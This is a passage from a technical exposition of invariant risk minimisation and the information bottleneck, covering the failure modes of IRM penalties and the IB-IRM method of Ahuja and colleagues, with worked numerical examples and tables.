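Replacing the constraint with a penalty creates another gap between the principle and the method. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, study how much of a spurious feature remains once training under a penalty has settled. They apply Landau theory, which physicists use to describe phase transitions, such as the loss of magnetisation in a heated magnet. Near the transition the magnetisation is small, so the lowest powers in an expansion of the energy determine whether it vanishes. Similarly, when a penalty has nearly removed a feature, the lowest-order terms of the objective determine whether the feature's weight reaches zero.

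In their simplest model, the weight on a feature is a product $\beta = w\theta$ of two parameters, like a single path through a two-layer network. The feature predicts the label with strength $a$, and its relation to the label varies between environments by an amount $\gamma$. The curvature of the loss is $m$, and $\mu$ is the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters. One invariance penalty, of strength $\lambda_2$, acts on $w^2$. Another, of strength $\lambda_4$, acts on $w^2\theta^2$. Training settles at

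$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\left(|a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma)},\; 0\right)}{m + \lambda_4\gamma}.$$

Suppose $a = 0.8$, $m = \gamma = 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$. Without either penalty, the weight is 0.7. The quadratic penalty removes the feature at $\lambda_2 = 6.3$. The quartic penalty reduces the weight to 0.07 at $\lambda_4 = 9$ and to 0.007 at $\lambda_4 = 99$, but no finite strength reduces it to zero.

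The quadratic penalty can also shrink the weights of stable features. A stable feature with the same $a$ but $\gamma = 0.1$ keeps a nonzero weight until $\lambda_2 = 63$, so a wide range of penalty strengths removes the spurious feature and keeps this one. But at $\lambda_2 = 10$, its weight has already fallen from 0.70 to 0.47. A stable feature that predicted the label much less strongly could be removed before the spurious one.

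For one feature and squared loss, the gradient in the IRMv1 penalty is $2\beta(m\beta - a)$, so near $\beta = 0$ the penalty is approximately $4a^2w^2\theta^2$, a quartic term. In the one-feature model, IRMv1 therefore leaves some weight on a spurious feature at any finite $\lambda$ if $|a|$ exceeds $\mu$. The remaining weight may be too small to matter unless the feature takes an extreme value at test time.

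Wang and colleagues confirmed their predictions in small controlled experiments, including one with handwritten digits. Some of their penalties require knowing how much each feature's relation to the label varies across environments. They point out that associations in finitely many training environments do not uniquely determine that variation, so a practical method would still need further assumptions.

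### Sampling noise

The exact constraint has a different weakness, because finite samples almost never satisfy it. In the two-bit model with 25% label noise and colour flip probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30% in three environments, both full and linear IRM find the shape-only predictor. Kamath and colleagues imitated sampling noise by changing each probability slightly, for example setting the label noise to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% in the three environments. Linear IRM then returned the zero predictor, because the best weight on the shape was no longer identical across them.

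IRMv1 is less fragile when the penalty weight $\lambda$ is moderate. For small $\lambda$, its solutions on the exact and perturbed environments were similar, but at a larger $\lambda$ the solution on the perturbed environments switched abruptly to the zero predictor. Strengthening the penalty brings training closer to the exact constraint but makes it less tolerant of sampling noise. Kamath and colleagues suggest that raising $\lambda$ at a suitable rate as the dataset grows might achieve both aims, but they knew of no principled way to choose that rate.

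### When the right invariance selects the wrong predictor

Their paper also gives an example that does not involve approximation, in which full IRM, with unlimited data, identifies all the predictors that are invariant over $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ and still chooses the wrong one.

The example has two features, each with values $-1$, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label given either feature alone is 0.3 times that feature. The label's relation to the two features together changes between environments, so an invariant predictor can use either feature but not both.

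The first feature takes its three values equally often in every environment. The second is zero with probability $1/3 + 2\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between environments from $-1/6$ to $1/3$. The loss, half the mean squared error, is 0.47 for the first predictor and $0.47 + 0.09\theta$ for the second. If $\theta$ is negative in all training environments, IRM chooses the second. But as $\theta$ approaches $1/3$, the second feature is zero on almost every input, and the second predictor's loss rises to 0.5, the same as for a predictor that ignores the input.

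The loss of 0.03 is small, but a better solver would not prevent it. IRM keeps the average label for each feature value stable but lets the frequencies of the values change. Requiring the joint distribution of features and labels to stay the same would select the first predictor here, but no representation can meet this stricter requirement if one environment has more cows than another.

### Too few environments

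*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, studies full IRM with a linear representation and infinite data from each environment. The label $y$ is $-1$ or 1, and both groups of features are Gaussian:

$$Z_{inv} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_{inv},\, \sigma_{inv}^2 I), \qquad Z_{spu} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I).$$

Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ depend on the environment. The invariant features carry only part of the label information here, which is where the IRM constraint should work best.

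Whether invariant risk minimisation works depends on the number of environments $E$. If $E$ exceeds the number of spurious dimensions $d_e$, then under mild conditions every non-trivial linear solution that satisfies the constraint uses only invariant features. If $E$ is at most $d_e$ and the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, the best solution uses spurious features.

An example with two spurious features shows why. Let their variance be 1, and let $\mu_e$ be (3, 1) in the first environment and (1, 3) in the second. Each feature alone is more reliable in one environment than in the other, so the constraint rules it out. But the sum of the two features has mean $4y$ and variance 2 in both environments. If the classes are equally common, the log-odds of label 1 are 4 times the sum in both environments, so the sum satisfies the constraint exactly.

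Suppose there is also one invariant feature with mean $y$ and variance 1. A classifier that uses only this feature has a 16% error rate. One that uses only the sum of the spurious features has a 0.2% error rate in both training environments. If a new environment reverses the sign of both means, the second classifier's error rate rises to 99.8%, while the first classifier's stays at 16%.

A third environment with $\mu_e = (2, 1)$ would reveal the problem, because the sum of the two spurious features would have mean $3y$ there. No other combination of them has the same relation to the label in all three environments. In general, each additional environment removes one dimension of spurious features from the solution.

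This count is exact and less demanding than the regression theorem's, which depends on the full input dimension. But ten camera sites would be enough for at most nine spurious dimensions, and photographs probably have many more. The result also requires overlapping classes, so it does not apply to the binary example with clean labels, where more environments do not help.

How environments vary matters too. Kamath and colleagues describe a continuous path of two-bit environments. In the first part, the label noise stays at 10% while the colour's flip probability rises from 0 to 30%. In the second, only the label noise changes. Even across infinitely many training environments from the first part, the shape would appear invariant, but its relation to the label would still change in the second.

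They do give a positive result for environments whose probabilities depend analytically on some parameters, which means roughly that the probabilities in one small region of parameter values determine them everywhere. If there are also finitely many inputs and labels, almost any two environments are enough for full IRM to identify every invariant predictor. Their proof for the linear form needs a continuum of environments.

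### A near-optimal solution that fails far from the training data

For non-linear representations, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs a classifier that uses only the invariant features in some regions and all the features, as ERM does, everywhere else. Those regions are balls, one around each mean of the spurious features in the training environments, and each ball is large enough to contain nearly all the examples with that mean.

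The fraction of training examples outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{8}\,d_e \min(\epsilon - 1,\, (\epsilon-1)^2)\right),$$

where $\epsilon > 1$ controls the size of the balls. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and $\epsilon = 1.5$, this is about one example in 37 trillion. The gradient penalty is proportional to $p_\epsilon^2$, apart from factors that grow much more slowly, so it is practically zero. No realistic dataset could distinguish this classifier from the invariant one.

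The classifier behaves very differently in a test environment whose spurious mean is far from all the training means. With ten training environments and a variance of 1, a distance of about 4.2 times $\sqrt{d_e}$ is enough to put at least 99.9% of the test examples outside the balls. That is only about four times as far as an ordinary training example lies from its own mean. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, the error exceeds 97%.

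Solving the penalised problem perfectly would not rule out this classifier. It can have a lower loss than the invariant predictor on the few training examples outside the balls, so it may be the preferred solution. Training environments that covered all the test conditions would rule it out, but ERM would then probably do well too. However, the theorem does not show that gradient descent would find such a classifier, and a network may be unlikely to learn a rule that switches exactly at the edge of its training data.

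### Why gradient descent is slow

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask why ERM relies on spurious features even in easy tasks. The invariant features in their tasks determine the label perfectly, unlike those in the other papers' noisy-label examples, and have the same distribution in every environment. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, is independent of the invariant features given the label, and is not mixed with them in the input.

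Their simplest task is the binary example with both features coded as $-1$ and 1. The background agrees with the shape in a fraction $p$ of the training examples. Nagarajan and colleagues replace logistic loss by exponential loss, $e^{-s}$ for an example with label 1 and score $s$, because its training dynamics are similar and easier to solve. If both weights start at zero and the learning rate is tiny, then after training time $t$

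$$w_{inv} + w_{spu} = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_{inv} - w_{spu} = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t).$$

The first row of the next table shows the weights early in training with $p = 0.9$. The last column gives the background value below which the classifier mislabels an example with $x_{inv} = 1$.

| Training time $t$ | $w_{inv}$ | $w_{spu}$ | Ratio $w_{spu}/w_{inv}$ | Errors below $x_{spu} =$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
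| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 | $-1.4$ |
| 100 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 0.26 | $-3.8$ |
| 10,000 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 0.13 | $-7.9$ |
| 1,000,000 | 13.3 | 1.1 | 0.08 | $-12.1$ |

The spurious weight never falls but rises towards $\frac{1}{2}\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is about 1.1. It becomes relatively less important only because the invariant weight keeps growing. The invariant weight grows as the logarithm of training time $t$, so the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight shrinks roughly as $1/\ln t$. A ratio of 0.01 would require a training time of about $10^{48}$. With a learning rate of 0.001, even a training time of one million corresponds to a billion steps.

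The delay begins in the first steps of training, when all examples have about the same loss and so contribute about equally to the gradient. The majority whose background agrees with the label outweighs the minority, so the spurious weight grows at a rate of $2p - 1$, or 0.8 here, compared with 1 for the invariant weight. Once the classifier fits all the examples well, their gradients become tiny, and training corrects the early mistake very slowly.

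Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance between the groups a statistical skew. To isolate its effect in neural networks, they made two copies of a set of images without spurious features. They added a spurious feature that agreed with the label to one copy, and one that contradicted the label to the other. They duplicated the first copy until it was ten times as large as the second. Duplication does not change where any example lies, but networks trained on the unbalanced set were less robust to changes in the spurious feature. This happened with both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

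The experiments concern ERM, but IRMv1 offers little protection in the binary example, because its penalty almost vanishes there too.

### Why a large margin helps only sometimes

With unlimited time, gradient descent on the binary example converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This classifier gives the background no weight because, for each label, the examples with the usual and the unusual background are equally far from the boundary that uses only the shape. Tilting that boundary would bring one of the two groups closer to it.

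Real data may not have that symmetry. Suppose the background takes the values $-2$ and 2, and the training examples with label 1 are the first two points in this table. The examples with label 0 are their mirror images.

| Point $(x_{inv}, x_{spu})$ | Score for weights (1, 0) | Score for weights (0.4, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 2)$, usual background | 1 | 1 |
| $(4, -2)$, unusual background | 4 | 1 |
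| $(1, -2)$, test only | 1 | $-0.2$ |

Both classifiers label the training examples correctly. A point's distance from the boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by the length of the weight vector. The smallest distance for any training point is 1 for the shape-only classifier and 2 for the classifier with weights (0.4, 0.3), which is the maximum-margin solution. The maximum-margin classifier mislabels the test point because the point's two feature values both occurred in training, but never together.

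Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. Large groups are more likely to contain unusual examples close to the boundary, such as an animal in a strange pose. A classifier can use the background to classify the many examples with the usual background, and it needs the shape only for the small group of exceptions, which is easier to separate. Using random features of handwritten digits, they found that separating the classes with a fixed margin required a longer weight vector as the number of examples grew.

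They turn this observation into a bound. Let $\kappa$ be the length of the invariant weight vector needed for the minority, divided by the length needed for all the data. If the background is $-1$ or 1 and the required margin is 1, the spurious weight of the maximum-margin classifier is at least about $1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa}$. At $\kappa = 0.01$ this is 0.8, so reversing the background can turn a score of 1 into $-0.6$. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, a separate upper bound on the spurious weight falls towards zero.

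Geometric skew can matter even when the obvious spurious feature is unrelated to the label. The team tinted most of a set of cat and dog pictures blue and the rest green, independently of the animal. When they tinted all the test pictures green, a neural network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They attribute this to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels.

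### What a perfect solver would change

These failures need different remedies, and a better optimiser would remove only some of them.

| Failure | Cause | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear IRM accepts extra predictors | Approximation | Solving full IRM |
| A quartic penalty leaves some spurious weight | Approximation | An exact constraint |
| Sampling noise leaves only the zero predictor | Finite data | More data and a suitable tolerance |
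| Spurious features combine into one that looks invariant | Too few environments | More environments than spurious dimensions |
| A classifier changes its rule outside the training region | Incomplete coverage of test conditions | Training environments that cover them |
| The spurious weight fades logarithmically | Optimisation | Unlimited training time |
| The maximum-margin classifier uses the background | Geometry of the training examples | Equally hard examples in both groups |
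| An invariant feature stops varying | The IRM objective itself | A criterion besides invariance |

A perfect solver for IRMv1 would fix the slow convergence in the binary example, but it would return the wrong predictor more reliably in the two-bit example. A solver for full IRM would fix the two-bit example but would still accept the sum of spurious features when there are too few environments.

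The case against the method is therefore strongest for partially informative features, where a better approximation or more environments can restore the invariant predictor. With fully informative features, even an exact solver may not be enough. Gradient descent eventually finds the right classifier in the binary example because it tends towards a large margin, which the invariance constraint does not require. Ahuja and colleagues later showed that adding a variance penalty makes gradient descent converge much faster in that example.

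## How does the information bottleneck select the right classifier?

When the invariant features are fully informative, many classifiers fit the training data equally well, and most of them give some weight to the background. Among these, the information bottleneck selects the classifier whose score has the lowest entropy. Using the background makes the score more varied without making the predictions more accurate, so the selected classifier ignores it. Ahuja and colleagues used this idea to prove a guarantee for linear classification and, for practical use, to design a penalty on the variance of a model's output.

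### Compression as a criterion

In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) studied how to summarise a signal when only part of it matters. A transcript of speech has far lower entropy than the sound recording and keeps all the words, but it is a poor summary for identifying the speaker. Which information is relevant therefore depends on a second variable, which in classification is the label.

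Entropy is the average number of bits that an efficient code needs to record a variable $T$:

$$H(T) = -\sum_t P(t)\log_2 P(t).$$

The mutual information between an input $X$ and its summary $T$ is $I(X;T) = H(T) - H(T \mid X)$, where $H(T \mid X)$ is the entropy that remains in $T$ for someone who knows $X$. Tishby and colleagues look for the summary that minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

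The number $\beta$ controls the trade-off. At $\beta = 0$ the best summary maps every input to the same point, and larger values preserve more detail. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) uses the data processing inequality to show that no summary can contain more information about the label than the input does. Fully informative invariant features reach this limit, because the rest of the input adds no information about the label.

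Ahuja and colleagues minimise $H(T)$ rather than $I(X;T)$. Tishby and colleagues caution that the summary's entropy is normally not the quantity to minimise, but they allow partly random summaries. If $T$ is a deterministic function of $X$, like the output of a trained model, then $H(T \mid X) = 0$ and the two quantities are equal.

The table applies the criterion to the binary example, in which the label equals $X_{inv}$ and the background $X_{spu}$ agrees with the label in 90% of training examples.

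| Features kept | Entropy | Lowest training error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 50% |
| $X_{spu}$ | 1 bit | 10% |
| $X_{inv}$ | 1 bit | 0% |
| Both | 1.47 bits | 0% |

Keeping both features takes 1 bit for the shape and another 0.47 bits to record whether the background agrees with it. The only options with no training error are this one and $X_{inv}$ alone, which takes just 1 bit. The bottleneck therefore selects the right feature here without comparing environments.

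The saving depends on how often the background contradicts the shape. If the two agree in 99% of examples, dropping the background saves only 0.08 bits. If they always agree, it saves nothing, and the background alone is as good as the shape by both measures.

The method also has to measure the entropy of the scores, not of the predicted labels. Every classifier with zero error predicts the same training labels, so the entropy of the predicted labels is 1 bit for all of them. The scores differ, since the weights (1, 0) produce two different scores, with an entropy of 1 bit, while the weights (1, 0.9) produce four, with an entropy of 1.47 bits. A flexible network could still pass this test while relying on the background. It could compute the score from both features and then round it to 0 or 1 inside the representation, which would give an entropy of 1 bit. The main theorem excludes this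 by considering only linear representations.

### Why the bottleneck does not replace invariance

The bottleneck measures relevance on the training distribution, so it does not exclude a spurious feature that predicts the training labels well. Ahuja and colleagues illustrate this with two binary invariant features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The clean label is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and noise flips it with probability $q$. The spurious feature is a copy of the noisy label, flipped with a probability $c^e$ that varies between environments.

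Suppose that $q$ is 25% and that $c^e$ is 10% in one training environment and 20% in the other. The spurious feature then has a lower training error than the two invariant features, and it needs 1 bit where they need 2. A representation that combined the invariant features into the clean label would need 1 bit, but its training error would still be higher than the spurious feature's.

If training uses cross-entropy, IRM's invariance constraint solves this problem without the bottleneck. The constraint excludes the spurious feature for the same reason it excludes colour in the anti-causal digits. It allows the invariant features because the correct confidence for them is 75% in both environments.

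Ahuja and colleagues cite an earlier argument by Arpit and colleagues that bottleneck constraints filter out features that correlate weakly with the label. In this example, such a filter would remove the wrong features, because the stable relation to the label is the weaker one.

Some problems need both criteria, such as the earlier example with one spurious feature that copies $X_{inv}$ and another that copies the final label. Suppose noise flips 25% of the labels and the copy of $X_{inv}$ is wrong 10% of the time in both training environments. The copy of the label is wrong 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. The table gives the lowest possible cross-entropy loss in each environment, in bits.

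| Features kept | Same best classifier in both? | Lowest loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_{inv}$ | Yes | 0.81 and 0.81 | 1 |
| $X_{inv}$ and its copy | Yes | 0.81 and 0.81 | 1.47 |
| Copy of $X_{inv}$ | Yes | 0.88 and 0.88 | 1 |
| Copy of the label | No | 0.47 and 0.72 | 1 |
| $X_{inv}$ and the copy of the label | No | 0.40 and 0.60 | 1.88 and 1.93 |

A classifier needs both $X_{inv}$ and the copy of the label to reach the lowest training loss, so adding a bottleneck to ERM removes only the copy of $X_{inv}$, which is redundant. The invariance constraint removes the copy of the label but allows the copy of $X_{inv}$. Combining the bottleneck with the invariance constraint and a limit on the loss leaves only $X_{inv}$.

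Ahuja and colleagues prove a version of this result for any number of binary features. IRM fails and the combined method succeeds if there are at least two training environments and the copies of the label have a different flip probability in each. The invariant features and the label noise must also have the same distribution in every environment. The representation may only select features, not mix them, so the result doesn't extend directly to inputs such as photographs, where every pixel may depend on both shape and background.

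### The objective and the theorem

Ahuja and colleagues call the combined method IB-IRM. Let $\bar{h}$ be the entropy of the output and $\bar{R}$ the risk, both averaged over the training environments. Among the predictors that satisfy the IRM constraint, IB-IRM solves

$$\min \; \bar{h}(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad \bar{R}(w \circ \Phi) \leq r^{th}.$$

The threshold $r^{th}$ is the highest average training risk that the engineer accepts. IB-IRM picks a predictor with the lowest entropy among the invariant predictors that meet this threshold. IB-ERM drops the IRM constraint and picks a predictor with the lowest entropy among all those that meet the threshold.

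Which classifier is selected depends heavily on the error threshold. In the binary example, a threshold of 0% leaves $X_{inv}$ as the lowest-entropy option. At 10%, using $X_{spu}$ alone would also be allowed and would have the same entropy. At 50%, a constant prediction would have the lowest entropy.

The theorem of Ahuja and colleagues has two halves, which concern different tasks:

- Linear classification with fully informative invariant features. IB-ERM and IB-IRM both generalise to every permitted environment, while ERM and IRM fail. The invariant features must be bounded, strictly separable and have support overlap, but the spurious features may take any value at test. The threshold $r^{th}$ must equal the label noise $q$.
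- Linear regression with partially informative invariant features. IB-IRM and IRM both generalise, while IB-ERM and ERM fail. There must be more than $2d$ training environments in linear general position, as in the original IRM theorem.

The regression half adds little to the original guarantee. Given enough environments, only the zero predictor and the correct invariant predictor satisfy the constraint. The threshold has to exclude the zero predictor, which would otherwise be selected because it has the lowest entropy. In the regression example with two environments, the average error is 1.5 for the invariant predictor and 3 for the zero predictor, so any threshold from 1.5 to just below 3 works. The theorem as stated mistakenly also permits a threshold equal to the zero predictor's error, which would allow the zero predictor to be selected, but the proof uses the strict inequality.

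IB-IRM is the only one of the four methods that succeeds both when the invariant features are fully informative about the label and when they are partially informative. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend it to engineers who don't know which case they have. The recommendation combines a classification result for the fully informative case with a regression result for the partially informative case. For classification with partially informative features, the support comes from the narrower result on binary features.

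### Removing the noise from the score

The classification half assumes that, in every training environment, the spurious features satisfy

$$Z^e_{spu} = A Z^e_{inv} + W^e.$$

The matrix $A$ is the same in all training environments. The noise $W^e$ is bounded, has mean zero and is independent of the invariant features. The theorem's statement omits this independence, but the proof relies on it. The equation need not hold at test time.

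The proof takes any classifier that uses the spurious features and constructs a better one. Let $\phi_{inv}$ and $\phi_{spu}$ be the classifier's weights on the two groups of latent features. Substituting the equation for $Z^e_{spu}$ into its score gives

$$\underbrace{(\phi_{inv} + A^\top \phi_{spu}) \cdot Z^e_{inv}}_{s^+} \; + \; \underbrace{\phi_{spu} \cdot W^e}_{\eta}.$$

The part $s^+$ depends only on the invariant features, and $\eta$ is noise. The better classifier uses only $s^+$ as its score. It works because it assigns the same training labels and has strictly lower entropy.

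Dropping $\eta$ from $s^+ + \eta$ leaves the labels the same. A classifier with average error $q$ must recover the clean label of every training example, apart from a set with probability zero. When the invariant features have clean label 1, $s^+ + \eta$ must therefore be at least zero for every value of $\eta$, since the noise is independent of these features and any of its values can occur with them. Because $\eta$ has mean zero, at least one of its values is zero or negative. For that value, $s^+ \geq -\eta \geq 0$, so $s^+ also gives the right label. The same argument with signs reversed covers label 0.

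The entropy comparison uses independence again. If one knows $\eta$, the only uncertainty left in the full score is that of $s^+$, so

$$H(s^+ + \eta) - H(s^+) = I(s^+ + \eta;\, \eta).$$

The mutual information between the full score and the noise $\eta$ is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are independent. The features are bounded, so the full score has a largest value, which it reaches only when $\eta$ is also at its largest. The score and the noise are therefore dependent, so removing the noise lowers the entropy.

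For example, let $X_{inv}$ be $-1$ or 1 with equal probability, and let $X_{spu} = X_{inv} + W$, where $W$ is $-0.5$ or 0.5 with equal probability. The weights (1, 1) give the score $2X_{inv} + W$, which takes the values $-2.5$, $-1.5$, 1.5 and 2.5 and has an entropy of 2 bits. The weights (2, 0) remove the noise, giving the score $2X_{inv}$, which has an entropy of 1 bit and produces the same labels. If a test example has $x_{inv} = 1$ and $x_{spu} = -2$, the original classifier's score is $-1$, which gives the wrong label, while the new classifier's score is 2.

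No solution can use the spurious features, because every classifier that gives them weight has a better alternative. The last step of the proof needs support overlap for the invariant features. A solution predicts the correct clean label for every invariant value in training, so if the test environments contain no other invariant values, its error is $q$ in every environment. Without this overlap, the impossibility theorem applies again.

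The invariance constraint isn't needed in this half, because every classifier with error $q$ in each training environment satisfies it. The gap between the two classes isn't needed for the bottleneck to succeed either. The gap ensures that ERM and IRM also have solutions that put weight on spurious features, which is why they fail.

### How far the noise assumption reaches

The theorem does not strictly cover the binary example that motivated it. With both features coded as $-1$ and 1 and 90% agreement, the average of $X_{spu}$ given $X_{inv}$ is $0.8X_{inv}$. The remainder is 0.2 or $-1.8$ when $X_{inv} = 1$, but $-0.2$ or 1.8 when $X_{inv} = -1$. It has mean zero in both cases but depends on $X_{inv}$, and no other choice of $A$ makes it independent. The direct calculation of 1 bit against 1.47 bits still favours the shape, but the theorem doesn't support it. The argument can fail altogether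 for other forms of spurious correlation.

The version for discrete features has another gap, because it requires only that each component of the noise take at least two values, which does not prevent the components from cancelling. Suppose two background pixels always have the same colour in training. Their difference is always zero, so a classifier can add any multiple of it to its score without changing the score's entropy. The classifier will then fail when the two pixels have different colours in a test picture. For the theorem to hold, every combination of spurious features must contain some noise of its own. The continuous version guarantees this, because no weighted combination of components with a joint density is constant.

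### Does the minimum weight break the continuous proof?

Minimising entropy also causes a problem when features are continuous. Differential entropy, which replaces the sum in the definition with an integral, changes with the scale of the score. Dividing a score by 10 lowers its entropy by about 3.3 bits without changing any predicted label, so minimising entropy without further limits would shrink the score towards zero.

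Ahuja and colleagues prevent this by adding a small amount of independent noise to the output, which keeps its entropy from falling without limit, and by requiring the weights of the representation and the classifier to have at least a certain length. In their proof, they then repeat the comparison between the full score and $s^+$, but they don't check whether the weights behind $s^+$ are still long enough.

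An example shows why this omission matters. Suppose the representation is a single score, the labels are clean and the minimum length of the weight vector is 1. Let $X_{inv}$ be spread evenly over the intervals from $-2$ to $-1$ and from 1 to 2, and let $X_{spu} = X_{inv} + W$, with $W$ spread evenly between $-0.1$ and 0.1. All three classifiers in the table label every training example correctly.

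| Weights | Length | Differential entropy | Smallest distance of a training score from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, $-0.6$) | 1 | $-0.89$ bits | 0.14 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | $-1.32$ bits | 0.2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 bit | 1 |

Removing the noise from the score of (0.8, $-0.6$) gives the weights (0.2, 0). These have lower entropy, as the proof claims, but they are too short to be allowed. Any classifier that uses only $X_{inv}$ needs a weight of at least 1 in absolute value, so its entropy is at least 1 bit. The best permitted classifier therefore uses the spurious feature. The weights (0.8, $-0.6$) are large enough to meet the length requirement, but their contributions to the score nearly cancel on the training data. At test, an example with $x_{inv} = 1$ and $x_{spu} = 2$ gets a score of $-0.4$ and the wrong label. Adding a small enough amount of noise to the output would not change the ranking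 of the classifiers.

So the continuous theorem is incorrect with this lower bound. The maximum length that Ahuja and colleagues also impose doesn't cause a problem, because shortening an overlong weight vector only lowers the entropy further. The discrete version needs no minimum length, because Shannon entropy doesn't depend on scale, so it avoids the problem.

The argument works if we replace the minimum length with a requirement that every training score be at least 1 away from zero on the correct side. Removing the noise preserves this property for the same reason it preserves the labels. In the example, the weights (0.8, $-0.6$) must then be scaled up about sevenfold, which raises their entropy to 1.95 bits, so (1, 0) is selected because its entropy is only 1 bit. Ordinary classification losses have a similar effect in practice, because they are high when scores are close to zero.

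### From entropy to variance

Entropy is hard to minimise by gradient descent, since it depends on the whole distribution of outputs. Ahuja and colleagues replace it in two steps. They pool the environments, which can only raise the entropy, because the pooled output also varies between environments. They then use the fact that, among continuous variables with a given variance, a Gaussian has the highest entropy:

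$$h(\Phi) \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(2\pi e\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)\right).$$

Lowering the variance lowers this upper limit. The variance cannot fall below zero, so the method no longer needs added output noise. The practical objective is

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0} R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 + \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) \right].$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives IRMv1, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the practical version of IB-ERM. IB-ERM doesn't need environment labels, because it uses only the pooled loss and variance.

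Variance is a reasonable but inexact substitute for entropy. A score that is always $-1000$ or 1000 has an entropy of at most 1 bit and a very large variance, while a score with many closely spaced values can have high entropy and low variance. Variance alone cannot rank classifiers, because dividing all weights by 10 divides the variance by 100. It is informative only when combined with a loss that keeps the scores away from zero.

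In the binary example with features coded as $-1$ and 1, the weights (1, 0) give every example a score of exactly 1 in the right direction, and the score has a variance of 1. A classifier whose background weight is 0.9 times its shape weight needs the weights (10, 9) to reach at least 1 on every example, which gives its score a variance of 325. Relying on the background requires large weights because the background counteracts the shape in the minority of examples where they disagree.

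The choice of loss also matters. With squared loss and an average output of zero, the variance penalty divides every optimal weight by $1 + \gamma$ and leaves the ratios between them unchanged. In the two-environment regression example, ERM has weights (0.4, 0.6), and IB-ERM with $\gamma = 1$ has weights (0.2, 0.3). This is one way to see why the bottleneck does not stop ERM from relying on the spurious feature when that feature contains information about the label noise.

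The same shrinkage occurs in classification with squared loss, even when the invariant feature is fully informative. In the earlier example where that feature takes the values $-3$, $-1$, 1 and 3, the optimal weights keep the same ratio for every $\gamma$, so the classifier makes the same training errors as before. An entropy criterion that first required zero training error would rule out this classifier.

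Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that tighter approximations are worth developing, especially for high-dimensional representations. They cite image experiments by Kirsch and colleagues in which variance worked well as a stand-in for entropy.

### Why the penalty removes the background in the binary example

The binary example shows most clearly what the variance penalty does. Replace the two weights by the two scores that matter:

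$$x = w_{inv} + w_{spu}, \qquad y = w_{inv} - w_{spu}.$$

An example with label 1 has score $x$ if the background agrees with the shape and score $y$ if it does not. For label 0 the signs are reversed. If a fraction $p$ of the examples agree, the exponential loss is $pe^{-x} + (1-p)e^{-y}$. The average score is zero, so the variance is the average squared score, $px^2 + (1-p)y^2$. The IB-ERM objective is therefore

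$$p\left(e^{-x} + \gamma x^2\right) + (1-p)\left(e^{-y} + \gamma y^2\right).$$

The two brackets contain the same function, which has a single minimum. The best $x$ therefore equals the best $y$, so $w_{spu} = (x - y)/2$ is zero. The value of $p$ affects each group's weight but not its best score.

The common value $x^*$ satisfies $e^{-x^*} = 2\gamma x^*$. At $\gamma = 0.58$, which Ahuja and colleagues use for illustration, $x^*$ is about 0.515, so the classifier labels every training example correctly but with low confidence. A weaker penalty allows more confidence. For instance, $x^* = 2.86$ at $\gamma = 0.01$.

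Ordinary weight decay, which penalises $w_{inv}^2 + w_{spu}^2$, does not have this effect. In terms of the two scores, it equals $(x^2 + y^2)/2$, so it penalises both groups equally even though the loss gives them unequal weight. The best scores now satisfy

$$pe^{-x} = \gamma x, \qquad (1-p)e^{-y} = \gamma y.$$

Since $p$ is above 1/2, $x$ is larger than $y$ and the background keeps some weight. The table compares the two penalties for $p = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.58$.

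| Penalty | $x$ | $y$ | $w_{inv}$ | $w_{spu}$ | Ratio $w_{spu}/w_{inv}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight decay | 0.740 | 0.149 | 0.444 | 0.296 | 0.67 |

Weakening the weight decay helps slowly. The ratio is still 0.31 at $\gamma = 0.01$ and 0.15 at $\gamma = 0.0001$.

The difference comes from one term. Written in the original weights, the variance is

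$$w_{inv}^2 + w_{spu}^2 + 2(2p-1)\,w_{inv}w_{spu}.$$

Weight decay lacks the last term, which increases the penalty when two correlated features both have positive weight. At $p = 1/2$ the features are uncorrelated and the two penalties are identical.

Weight decay also depends on how the input mixes the latent features, as do penalties that favour few non-zero weights. Suppose one input coordinate is $X_{inv} + 0.9X_{spu}$ and the other is $X_{spu}$. A classifier with a single non-zero weight, on the first coordinate, makes no training errors but relies heavily on the background. The invariant classifier needs non-zero weights on both coordinates to cancel the background. In their presentation of the work, Ahuja and colleagues give this kind of mixing as the reason one cannot simply demand sparse latent features. The variance of the output is the same however the input mixes the features.

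### How much faster the background disappears

Without a penalty, gradient descent also approaches the invariant classifier in the binary example, but Nagarajan and colleagues showed that it does so only logarithmically. Without the penalty both scores grow for ever, whereas the variance penalty gives both groups the same finite target. Starting from zero weights, the scores follow

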